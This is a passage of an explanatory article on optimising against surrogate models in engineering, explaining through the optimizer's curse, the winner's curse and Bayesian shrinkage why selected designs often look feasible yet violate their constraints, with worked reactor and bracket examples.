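# Optimising against a surrogate model: why the selected designs can look feasible and fail, and how epistemic uncertainty helps

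## Surrogate models and the difference between predicted and true feasibility

A surrogate model is a fast mathematical approximation of a slow test or simulation. Engineers build one by running the test or simulation on a limited number of designs and fitting a formula or machine-learning model to the results. They use surrogates when finding a good design would take thousands of evaluations, each requiring hours of computing or a laboratory experiment. For example, simulating the airflow around a single wing shape can take days, but a surrogate predicts the result almost instantly, so a computer can search through a very large number of shapes.

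Most designs also have to meet limits, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum pressure, and engineers often use surrogates to predict whether a design will meet them. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) gives two reasons for this. Sometimes there is data but no known formula linking the design to the outcome. In other cases the formula exists but optimisation software cannot handle it, so engineers fit a surrogate to data generated from it. The applications the paper lists include the pressure drop in offshore oil pipelines, the peak temperature of a jet-engine turbine blade and the share of hydrogen that an operator can recover from underground storage.

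The surrogate predicts that a design found by such a search meets the limit, but the design may still violate it in reality. This happens more often than one would expect from the surrogate's average accuracy.

### A reactor with a minimum output

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) work through a complete example in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*. A reactor turns methane into benzene and hydrogen, and a membrane removes the hydrogen so that more of the methane reacts. The engineer chooses five values: the methane feed, the flow of helium sweep gas, the temperature (between about 997 and 1,348 kelvin), the tube diameter (0.5 to 2 cm) and the tube length (10 to 100 cm). The reactor must deliver a benzene flow of at least 50, in the study's units, at the lowest possible cost.

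One choice of the five numbers is a *design*, written x. The *objective*, c(x), is the quantity to minimise, here a weighted sum of the five numbers. A *constraint* is a limit the design must satisfy, and a design that satisfies it is *feasible*. By convention, the constraint is written h(x) ≤ 0. If F(x) is the benzene flow, then h(x) = 50 − F(x), which is negative when the flow exceeds the required 50 and positive when it falls short.

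Finding F(x) for one design means solving a system of differential equations. This calculation is the *oracle*: the expensive test or simulation whose answer counts as the truth. Ovalle and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random designs and added random noise to imitate measurement error. One of these designs had a tube 0.57 cm wide and 30.67 cm long at a temperature of 1,273 kelvin, and its recorded benzene flow was 37.45, well short of the requirement. From the 1,000 results they fitted surrogates that predict the flow for any design. Writing F̂(x) for the prediction and ĥ(x) for 50 − F̂(x), the problem that the engineer wants to solve and the problem that the computer solves are:

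True problem: minimise c(x) subject to h(x) ≤ 0

Problem actually solved: minimise c(x) subject to ĥ(x) ≤ 0

The limit ĥ(x) ≤ 0 is a *learned constraint*, and it is the only part that differs between the two problems. Both use the same known formulas for the cost and for some further limits, such as the rule that the tube must be 10 to 150 times as long as it is wide. Any mistake about feasibility therefore comes from the difference between h and ĥ.

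*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap the *residual*, h(x) − ĥ(x). For the reactor, it equals the predicted benzene flow minus the actual flow. The surrogate is optimistic about a design when the residual is positive, because the reactor will deliver less benzene than predicted, and pessimistic when the residual is negative.

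"True" feasibility here means feasibility according to the oracle, which may itself be a model, such as the differential equations that approximate a physical reactor. In another of their cases, Ovalle and colleagues look for the cheapest food-aid basket that recipients would find palatable, and no oracle for palatability exists. They trained a large neural network on all 5,000 recorded baskets and treated its predictions as the truth. This allows a fair comparison of methods, but recipients could still dislike a basket that the network predicts is palatable.

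### Common types of surrogate

Three families of model do most of this work.

- A Gaussian process treats the unknown response as a random function whose values at similar designs are correlated, and gives each design both a prediction and a standard deviation.
- A neural network passes the design through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights that a training algorithm has adjusted to fit the data.
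- A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts designs into groups by yes-or-no questions ("is the temperature below 1,200 kelvin?") and usually predicts the average result in the group.

The choice of surrogate depends partly on the amount of data and partly on the optimisation software. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*), so people with large datasets tend to use neural networks, whose estimates of their own uncertainty can be less reliable. A solver can represent tree ensembles and many neural networks exactly, as a set of linear inequalities with some yes-or-no variables, and can then find the best design according to the surrogate rather than just a good one.

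A surrogate can also predict whether a design is feasible instead of predicting a quantity. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) describe both options in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*. An engineer can fit a model to the benzene flow and apply the threshold of 50 to its predictions, or can label each past design "feasible" or "infeasible" and fit a model that predicts the probability of the label "feasible". Labels are the only option when the records show only whether each design passed or failed. However, they omit the distance to the limit, so a reactor that produced 49.9 gets the same label as one that produced 20.

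### Four outcomes of accepting or rejecting a design

The surrogate predicts that a design is either feasible or infeasible, and evaluating the design with the oracle would show whether that prediction is correct. The benzene flows in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Oracle: feasible, h(x) ≤ 0 | Oracle: infeasible, h(x) > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate accepts, ĥ(x) ≤ 0** | Correctly accepted (predicted 53, actual 51) | Falsely feasible (predicted 51, actual 48) |
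| **Surrogate rejects, ĥ(x) > 0** | Falsely rejected (predicted 48, actual 52) | Correctly rejected (predicted 40, actual 38) |

Since h(x) is the sum of ĥ(x) and the residual, a design is falsely feasible exactly when its residual is larger than the surplus that the surrogate predicts. The design in the upper right cell has a predicted surplus of 1 and a residual of 3. With the same residual and a predicted surplus of 5, it would have been feasible. An optimistic prediction therefore leads to false feasibility only when the predicted surplus is too small to cover the error.

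In most engineering settings, wrongly accepting a design does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If the surrogate wrongly rejects the cheapest workable reactor, the optimiser returns the next cheapest one that the surrogate accepts, and the owner loses the difference in price. But if the surrogate wrongly accepts a reactor, the owner may build one that cannot meet its production target. In the water networks that Thind and colleagues study, the equivalent failure is a junction without enough pressure. In the chemotherapy planning that Maragno and colleagues study, it would be a treatment that exceeds its toxicity limit.

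Suppose the owner can choose between a design that is certain to work and a doubtful one that is cheaper by d. If the doubtful design fails, the owner ends up worse off by K than with the safe one. With a probability p of failure, the doubtful design is better on average only if (1 − p)d > pK, which means p < d/(d + K). For a saving of 4 and a loss of 100, the probability of failure has to be below about 4%. Maragno and colleagues mention 0.5 as a natural threshold for the predicted probability that a design is feasible, but that is far too lenient for this owner, who needs a threshold of about 0.96.

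Accepting an infeasible design is usually worse than rejecting a feasible one, but the difference shrinks when a failure only means running one more test. Rejecting a feasible design can be the worse error when such designs are so rare that losing one leaves nothing to build. How serious a failure is depends mostly on whether anyone can test the selected design before committing to it.

### Offline and sequential settings

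In the *offline* setting, the dataset is fixed and no further tests are possible. The data might be past medical records or results from a test campaign whose budget has run out. The engineer fits the surrogate once, runs the optimiser once and has to act on the result, so a falsely feasible design is discovered only in use. The dataset may also cover parts of the design space poorly. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), which deals with constraints that nobody can query, gives a synthetic example in which a single surrogate for the whole design space led to a highly infeasible design because the training data were unevenly spread.

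In the *sequential* setting, the engineer can test each selected design with the oracle before choosing the next. *Optimization*, a chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, describes the basic loop. The engineer first tests a small set of designs spread over the design space, twelve in the chapter's two-variable example, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. The engineer then finds the design with the best prediction, tests it with the oracle, adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again. If the prediction was too optimistic, the error uses up one test, and the result corrects the surrogate in the region where the optimiser was searching.

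*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design of Insulated-Gate Bipolar Transistor Power* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, reports that the surrogate's first-round predictions were most optimistic for the designs with the lowest predicted stress in a ceramic layer. The predicted stress for those designs was too low by about a quarter. Two rounds of testing selected designs and refitting the surrogate removed most of the error at the designs that best balanced the competing objectives, but no new design had a lower ceramic stress than the best already in the database. The simulation used as the oracle also had errors, since changing its mesh (the grid on which it computes stress) changed the computed stress by as much as 16% for some designs.

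Offline and sequential methods treat regions of the design space with little data in opposite ways. Kim and colleagues describe the offline case as active learning with zero rounds. No later result can correct a mistake, so offline methods tend to avoid these regions. Sequential methods deliberately run some tests there to reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the response well enough. Projects often combine the two. For example, a team may test in sequence until the budget runs out and then make a final choice offline. Thind and colleagues consider a plant's surrogate, fitted once and reused whenever prices or demands change. Checking every new decision with the simulator would be too slow, but the operator can check a sample of decisions before using the surrogate.

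### Accuracy on typical designs

Before using a surrogate, engineers normally measure its accuracy on designs held out of the fitting. The reactor surrogates did well on this test. Ovalle and colleagues' neural network had a mean squared error of about 5% of the variance in the benzene data. Yet when they used this network or any of three tree-based surrogates in the learned constraint without a further safeguard, fewer than 90% of the reactors selected across 100 randomly generated cost functions met the benzene requirement.

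Thind and colleagues found a much larger failure rate on the same reactor. Their surrogate was an algebraic expression fitted to err on the pessimistic side at most training points, yet 48.8% of the selected designs failed. They also tried the Hanoi water network, a standard test problem in which the designer chooses pipe diameters and every junction must keep a pressure head of at least 30 metres. Although the surrogate explained more than 99% of the variance in its training data, 50.7% of the selected designs failed.

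These rates probably overstate what ordinary prices would produce, since two of the study's five families of cost functions steer the search towards designs where the surrogate is likely to be too optimistic. A close fit to training data is also weaker evidence of accuracy than good predictions for unseen designs. But the same pattern appears with surrogates that do predict unseen designs well. *HFORD* (2026) describes surrogates for on-chip inductor design that are accurate on held-out data, yet the designs selected with them meet the target according to the surrogate and clearly miss it in a full electromagnetic simulation. The paper calls this "optimization illusion".

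An accuracy test averages the surrogate's error over designs that come from the same source as the training data. For the reactor, at least four-fifths of random designs produce less than the required benzene, so the average mostly describes the error on infeasible designs. The optimiser instead picks a single design by comparing the surrogate's predictions, including their errors. Fang and Serra warn that this design may lie outside the dataset.

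A surrogate that is accurate on typical designs can be wrong about the one selected, partly because that design may be unlike those in the training data. Another cause is the optimiser's curse, in which the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate because it was chosen for having the highest one. This can happen even where data are plentiful.

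## Why the best-looking candidate is overestimated on average

Suppose an engineer estimates the value of several designs and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, so a design can rank first because it is good or because its value is overestimated, and usually both contribute. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours overestimated designs, even if the errors across all the designs average to zero. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it well enough.

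"Value" here means a quantity for which higher is better. When lower is better, as with a cost or a predicted constraint value, the lowest prediction tends to be too low.

### The proof

Write μᵢ for the true value of option i and Vᵢ for its estimate. The estimates are *unbiased* if, for fixed true values, Vᵢ would average out to μᵢ over many repetitions of the study. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then

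V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m

The first step holds because no option is truly better than m, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_k. The right-hand side averages zero because m does not depend on the estimates and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, so that shortfall cannot be negative on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay that presents this argument, adds that the average shortfall is zero only if the estimates are certain to rank the best option first.

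The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. It does require unbiased estimates, but a surrogate can have a bias that remains even with unlimited data. If that bias is optimistic, it adds to the overestimation caused by the curse.

The result also covers searches over a continuous range of decisions. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) considers a decision-maker who picks the decision that would have cost least on a sample of past data. On average, its cost in the sample is lower than its true cost. A shop that picks the stock level that would have been cheapest over the last 50 days should expect to pay more than that over the next 50. The reason is the same as in overfitting, where a model fits its training data better than it fits new data.

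### How large the overestimate is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that all three estimates are below a number v is Φ(v)³, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At v = 0 this is 1/8, so the highest estimate is too high seven times out of eight. On average it is too high by 0.85, which is the expected disappointment.

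The overestimate is proportional to the size of the errors. If three reactors were equally productive and a surrogate's errors in predicting their benzene flow had a standard deviation of 2, the highest prediction would be too high by 1.7 on average.

More options make the overestimate larger. For equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Number of options, N | Expected disappointment | Upper bound √(2 ln N) |
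|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The bound in the last column has a short derivation. Let M be the largest of N normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2)

The first inequality is Jensen's, which holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers is no greater than their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

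The bound σ√(2 ln N) on the expected disappointment holds even if the errors are correlated and the true values differ, because the error of the chosen option can never exceed the largest error in the set. The bound also grows slowly with N, and going from a thousand options to a million raises the expected disappointment by only half. This slow growth depends on the errors being normal, since normal errors are very rarely extreme. Heavy-tailed errors can make the overestimate grow much faster.

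### Correlated errors

An optimiser may compare millions of designs, but the surrogate makes fewer independent errors than that. If it overestimates one reactor, it probably overestimates a reactor with a tube a millimetre longer by about the same amount, because the same few data points determine both predictions.

Smith and Winkler show the effect with two equally good options. The estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks an option with such an estimate. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Negative correlation makes the average overestimate larger. When the two errors always have opposite signs, the decision-maker always picks the option whose estimate is too high.

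For a larger set, suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a part common to all the options and a part of its own. The common part shifts all the estimates equally, so it does not affect which option ranks first, and it averages out to zero. The expected disappointment therefore depends only on the separate parts, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). With thirty equally good options, it falls from 2.04σ when the errors are independent to 1.02σ when their correlation is 0.75. Four options with independent errors would give about the same disappointment, so the *effective* number of options is about four.

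The number of designs the optimiser evaluates is thus a poor guide to the size of the curse. Testing ten thousand small variations on one reactor adds little to the effective number, much less than extending the search to regions where the surrogate's errors are unrelated to its errors near that reactor.

### Options that truly differ

Overestimation is worst when the options are equally good, because no option has a real advantage that could outweigh the errors. Smith and Winkler also examined three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their 2006 paper gave the wrong disappointment figures for this case. A reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, attributing the mistake to their simulation model. The wrong figures still appear elsewhere, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

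| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, corrected | Figure printed in 2006 | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

In the 2006 figures, the curse mostly disappears once the options differ by as much as a typical error. In the corrected figures, nearly two-thirds of it remains at that point, and it becomes small only when the options differ by two or three times the typical error.

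*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overestimate as (1 − h²)·s·κ when the true values themselves vary at random. Here s is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (2.04 for thirty options). With thirty options and errors of standard deviation 1, the expected overestimate falls from 2.04 when the options are identical to 1.44 when their true values have a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.65 when that standard deviation is 3.

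Once a search has discarded the poor designs, the good ones that remain differ little from each other, and this is when the highest estimate is least reliable.

### Earlier versions and the winner's curse in auctions

Before the idea had its current name, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, used it in 1971 to try to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which oil companies bought in sealed-bid auctions, had earned the industry so little. They hypothesised that a company's estimates could be right on average over all the tracts it bid for and still be too high for the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes this hypothesis and supports it with a mathematical model.

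According to *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988), Brown pointed out in 1974 that a firm that considers many investment projects and adopts a few will tend to earn less than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased over the full set. In 1984 Harrison and March called the gap between what a decision-maker expects and what follows "postdecision surprise". In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more candidates will hire a better one, but that person is also more likely to fall short of the department's expectations.

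Brown's firm has no competitors, which makes its problem an optimiser's curse. The oil companies faced the *winner's curse*, in which many bidders each estimate the value of one object and the most optimistic tends to win. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) separates two corrections that a bidder must make. In its laboratory auctions, each of n bidders receives a signal that is equally likely to lie anywhere within a distance ε of the object's true value. The bidder with the highest signal should expect the object to be worth less than the signal by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 60% of ε with four bidders and 75% with seven. An engineer comparing n equally good designs with errors of this kind would need the same correction. The bidder should bid lower still, by roughly another 2ε/(n + 1), because a bid equal to the object's expected value brings no profit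 on average. This second reduction depends on how rivals bid, and it does not apply when one person chooses among designs and can see every estimate.

Experiments suggest that people do not make the first correction unprompted. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. Kagel and Levin note that a few wildly high bids raised that average a lot, but inexperienced bidders in their own auctions also lost money, an average of $2.57 per auction where the theory predicted a profit of $1.90. The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. Thaler reports that one study of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, while another study of the same sales found profits using different discount rates and oil prices.

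Selection can also make unbiased forecasts look misleading. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large infrastructure projects tend to cost more and attract less demand than their planners forecast, and attributed this to deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) replied that this pattern will appear whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Their argument does not rule out misrepresentation, but it means that cost overruns and demand shortfalls alone cannot prove it.

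This effect occurs even with a single proposal if someone has to approve it. Suppose that a project would actually lose an amount e, that its appraisal is unbiased with an error whose standard deviation is e, and that the authorities go ahead only if the appraisal is positive. When the project goes ahead, the appraisal is too high by about 1.53e on average.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker had reason to expect before the analysis. A *prior distribution* describes those expectations, and Bayes' rule combines it with the estimate to give a *posterior distribution*. Suppose that true values follow a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the estimate of option i has a normal error with standard deviation σᵢ. The posterior mean is then

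μ̂ᵢ = m + wᵢ(Vᵢ − m), where wᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²)

The weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. It is strongest for the estimates with the largest errors.

Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 and an error standard deviation of 2, so its weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its posterior mean is 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, so its weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and its posterior mean is 1.6. B is therefore the better choice, even though A has the higher estimate. A true value of 3 would be very unusual under this prior, but an error of 3 would not be unusual for an estimate as rough as A's. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the weights are equal, and shrinkage changes the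 forecasts but not the ranking.

If the prior and the error model are correct, the highest posterior mean does not suffer from the same curse, even though it too is the maximum of a set of uncertain numbers. The posterior mean μ̂ᵢ is by definition the average true value of option i given all the estimates. The estimates also determine which option, k, ranks first, so learning that k came first adds no information. Its average true value is still μ̂_k, and the average disappointment is zero. The argument works for any number of options and any rule that picks an option based on the estimates.

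An unbiased estimate is right on average over the estimates a study might have produced for fixed true values. But an engineer choosing a design knows the estimates, not the true values. The relevant guarantee is therefore that of a correct posterior, whose mean is right on average over the true values that could have produced those estimates.

With thirty options whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 2.89. The weight on the estimate is one half, so that option's posterior mean and true value both average 1.44. With more options, the highest estimate would on average be further from the prior mean, so the same weight would reduce it by more.

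*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by posterior mean also leads to better choices on average. However an option is chosen, its average true value equals its average posterior mean, so no rule can do better than always picking the highest posterior mean.

The type of surrogate therefore matters. A Gaussian process starts from a prior over possible responses, and its prediction is the posterior mean. If its prior and noise model were correct, its prediction for the selected design would not be optimistic on average, however extensively the optimiser had searched. A neural network fitted by ordinary least squares has no such guarantee.

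### When nobody knows the prior

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking, "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf, or probability density function, describes a distribution such as the prior.) The immunity to selection holds only if the assumed prior matches how the true values vary. A very wide prior offers almost no protection, although it seems cautious. In the example with thirty options, an engineer who assumed a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of the true 1 would shrink the highest estimate by only 1%, predict 2.86 and get 1.44 on average. If true values did vary that widely, shrinking by 1% would be right, because real differences would almost always outweigh the errors. But people often use a wide prior to express ignorance, when the options in fact differ little.

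The usual reply is to use a *hierarchical prior*, which treats the mean and spread of the true values as unknowns to be inferred from the whole set of estimates. The variance of the estimates is roughly τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the errors. If thirty estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1, and the appropriate weight on each estimate is about one half. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the result as shrinkage towards a mixture of the overall prior mean and the average of the estimates.

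A classical result by Charles Stein supports this. He showed in 1955 that, for three or more normal means, separate estimates are never the best available. As Morris and Lysy (2012) explain in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, shrinking them towards any fixed point by a suitable, data-dependent amount lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. A poor guess about the prior mean therefore need not increase that total. But because the result concerns the total over all the options, it does not guarantee an accurate forecast for the top-ranked one.

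Learning the prior also takes a reasonable number of options. Suppose the true variance of the estimates is 2, as above, but there are only three estimates. Their observed variance will be below 1 about 39% of the time, and the simple calculation would then give no difference between the options. With thirty estimates, this happens about 1% of the time. The method also assumes that the options are similar enough to share a prior, so it will underrate a design that really is exceptional.

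*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) offers some practical evidence that imperfect assumptions can be good enough. In simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, its shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong. The hierarchical reply is convincing for settings like this, where there are many similar comparisons to learn from, but weaker for a one-off design problem with a handful of results.

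Ben-Haim's own proposal uses no priors. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value c and picks the option with the largest (Vᵢ − c)/σᵢ, which is the number of standard deviations by which the estimate Vᵢ can be too high before the true value falls below c. If c is 1, option A above can tolerate an error of one standard deviation and option B an error of two, so the rule picks B. If c is above about 1.67, it picks A. The rule suits problems with a firm requirement, but it does not correct the estimate of the chosen option's value.

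The engineer can also avoid this overestimation by choosing a design with one set of estimates and then forecasting its value with a new, independent, unbiased estimate. The forecast is then unbiased without any prior, because the new error had no influence on the choice. However, data kept back for the forecast cannot help with the choice.

### Overestimation and regret

An overestimated option may still be the best one available. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two ways of measuring the overestimate from the loss caused by a wrong choice:

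- the *selective* winner's curse, V_k − μ_k, compares the highest estimate with the true value of the chosen option, and is what Smith and Winkler call disappointment;
- the *global* winner's curse, V_k − μ_m, compares it with the true value of the best option;
- *regret*, μ_m − μ_k, is the true value lost by not choosing the best option.

The first quantity minus the second equals the third. When three options are all worth 0, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero, since every choice is equally good. Picking at random among options that differ in value leads to no disappointment on average but plenty of regret.

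This identity also seems to explain the mistake in Smith and Winkler's 2006 figures. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22. This exceeds the best option's value by 0.22, the figure they printed. The corrected figure, 0.54, is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the option chosen. The difference of 0.32 is the average regret, which comes from the 27% of cases in which a worse option has the highest estimate.

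Choosing the best candidate and forecasting its performance call for different methods. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare several treatments, such as versions of a web page. Raw averages worked best for choosing a treatment because they use all the data to find the winner. They were adequate for forecasting the winner's performance only when the treatments differed a lot. When the differences were small or absent, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and the rest to forecast.

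Choosing by raw estimates works less well when some estimates are much less accurate than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels have random errors of up to about 20 coins either way. In the commenter's simulation, five of these nine labels showed more than 50, and the highest showed 60. Someone who chose the box with the highest label would have expected 60 coins but received 45, when another box held 50.

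Even when the choice is right, relying on its inflated estimate can cause problems later. In *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a plan with a separate decision for each of many possible situations. Picking the option with the higher estimate each time may be sensible, but averaging those estimates overstates the plan's value. A budget based on the plan would then be too large. Likewise, the reactor with the highest predicted benzene flow may well be the best available and still be falsely feasible.

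## How the selection bias produces designs that only look feasible

In the reactor problem, the surrogate's errors affect only which designs the optimiser may choose from, not their cost. The optimiser's curse still appears, because designs that break the limit are often cheaper than designs that meet it. An optimiser that looks for the cheapest accepted design therefore tends to find one that the surrogate accepted by mistake.

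### Why the search ends at the limit

Meeting a requirement usually means accepting a worse value of the objective. In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) give the example of an aircraft wing that should be as light as possible. The designer removes material until the wing starts to break under load, and the best design is the last one before that point. In all the real-world benchmark problems they analysed, the best design lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs. They expect this when the limit comes from physics, but a limit that a user imposes may leave the best design well inside the feasible region.

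Suppose a design meets the limit with some margin, and a small change would lower its cost. If the change is small enough, the new design still meets the limit, so the first design did not have the lowest cost. The search can therefore stop only where no small change lowers the cost or where some limit blocks every change that would. When the cost is a weighted sum of the design variables, as it is for the reactor, some change always lowers it, so the search always ends at a limit.

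That limit may be a simple bound, such as the shortest allowed tube, instead of the learned constraint. A constraint is *active* when the design meets it with nothing to spare. In one experiment by Thind and colleagues, the learned constraint, with a margin added, was active for 64% of the selected reactors and for 70% of the selected operating points of a second chemical plant.

The optimiser uses ĥ, so it stops where ĥ(x) = 0. The design there has no predicted margin to cover an error, so any positive residual makes it infeasible.

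If the surrogate's residual at the constraint boundary were equally likely to be positive or negative, half of the selected designs would fail. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, found this proportion in a design for a pair of telecommunication satellites. They first maximised one satellite's working life as if every quantity were known exactly. The resulting design sat exactly on two limits, one on the time taken to reach the final orbit and one on propellant. When they then let 18 quantities vary, including thruster efficiency, the design violated each of these limits in about 50% of cases and almost never violated the others. The uncertainty in this study was physical, not surrogate error, but having no margin has the same effect in both cases.

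### Why optimistic errors win

A failure rate of one half assumes that the search has only one candidate for the optimum. Usually it has many and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose an engineer can make a bracket from any of ten alloys, and the cheapest bracket that is strong enough actually costs 100 for every alloy. The surrogate is equally likely to underestimate or overestimate this minimum cost, independently for each alloy, and the optimiser picks the alloy with the lowest predicted minimum. The resulting bracket is strong enough only if the surrogate overestimated the minimum for all ten alloys, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The probability of failure is therefore 99.9%, compared with 75% for two alloys.

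The optimiser's curse also applies to the cost of meeting the limit. An optimistic residual makes a bracket that is too weak appear to meet the limit, and that bracket costs less than the ones whose strength the surrogate predicted correctly.

A more general result needs no assumption about the errors. Let x* be the cheapest design that is truly feasible, and suppose the surrogate accepts it. Ties aside, the optimiser then returns either x* or a cheaper design, which must be infeasible. It can return a different feasible design only if the surrogate wrongly rejects x*.

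Thind and colleagues found, on the reactor and the second plant, that the surrogate's inaccuracy at selected designs was not due only to their closeness to the boundary. They added a margin to the prediction, sized to cover the true value at about 90% of random designs. They then measured how often it covered the true value at the selected designs and at random designs equally close to the boundary. Coverage at random designs in general was between 89.5% and 99% in all 30 runs. At the selected designs, it fell below 90% in 26 runs, and to 17% in the worst. In almost every run, it was also 12 to 70 percentage points lower than at the equally close random designs.

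In a second test, a penalty pulled the search towards a fixed feasible point. As the penalty grew, coverage at the selected designs rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This is weaker evidence, because a strong enough penalty brings every search close to that point.

### A worked example

Suppose N cheap designs each break the limit by 1 unit, so h(x) = 1, and the surrogate's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The surrogate accepts one of these designs only if the residual is at least 1, which is two standard deviations. The probability of that is 2.3%. If the errors are independent, the probability that the surrogate accepts at least one of the N designs is

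1 − (1 − 0.023)^N

Suppose the surrogate also correctly accepts a feasible design that costs more than all of them. The optimiser returns this design only if the surrogate rejects every cheaper one. The middle column below therefore also gives the probability that the selected design is infeasible. The other two columns repeat the calculation for smaller and larger violations.

| Number of cheap designs, N | Each breaks the limit by 0.5 | Each breaks it by 1 | Each breaks it by 1.5 |
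|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

With 30 cheap but infeasible designs, a surrogate that correctly rejects 97.7% of such designs still gives the engineer one of them half the time. When the surrogate accepts a design that breaks the limit by 1, the residual averages 1.19, so the design appears to meet the limit with 0.19 to spare on average and is unlikely to look suspicious.

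If a more accurate surrogate reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.25, the probability of accepting at least one of 1,000 designs that break the limit by 1 drops to about 3%. But designs that break it by 0.5 are now as likely to be accepted as those that break it by 1 were before. Where designs with every size of violation are available, better accuracy mainly makes violations smaller rather than rarer, because only the sign of the residual determines whether a design at the boundary is accepted. Whether a smaller violation is acceptable depends on the application.

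### When the errors are correlated

Suppose the 1,000 designs that break the limit by 1 fall into ten families of 100 similar designs. Suppose also that the surrogate's errors are identical within a family and independent between families. The surrogate then makes only ten independent errors, and the probability that it accepts at least one bad design drops from nearly 100% to 21%.

The surrogate accepts about 23 bad designs on average in both cases, but with correlated errors they come in groups. Four times out of five it accepts none, and otherwise it accepts at least one whole family of 100. If the selected design fails its test and the engineer moves on to the next cheapest, that one will probably come from the same family and fail too. Refitting the surrogate after the first test works much better, because one result can correct the error for the whole family.

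### Several learned constraints

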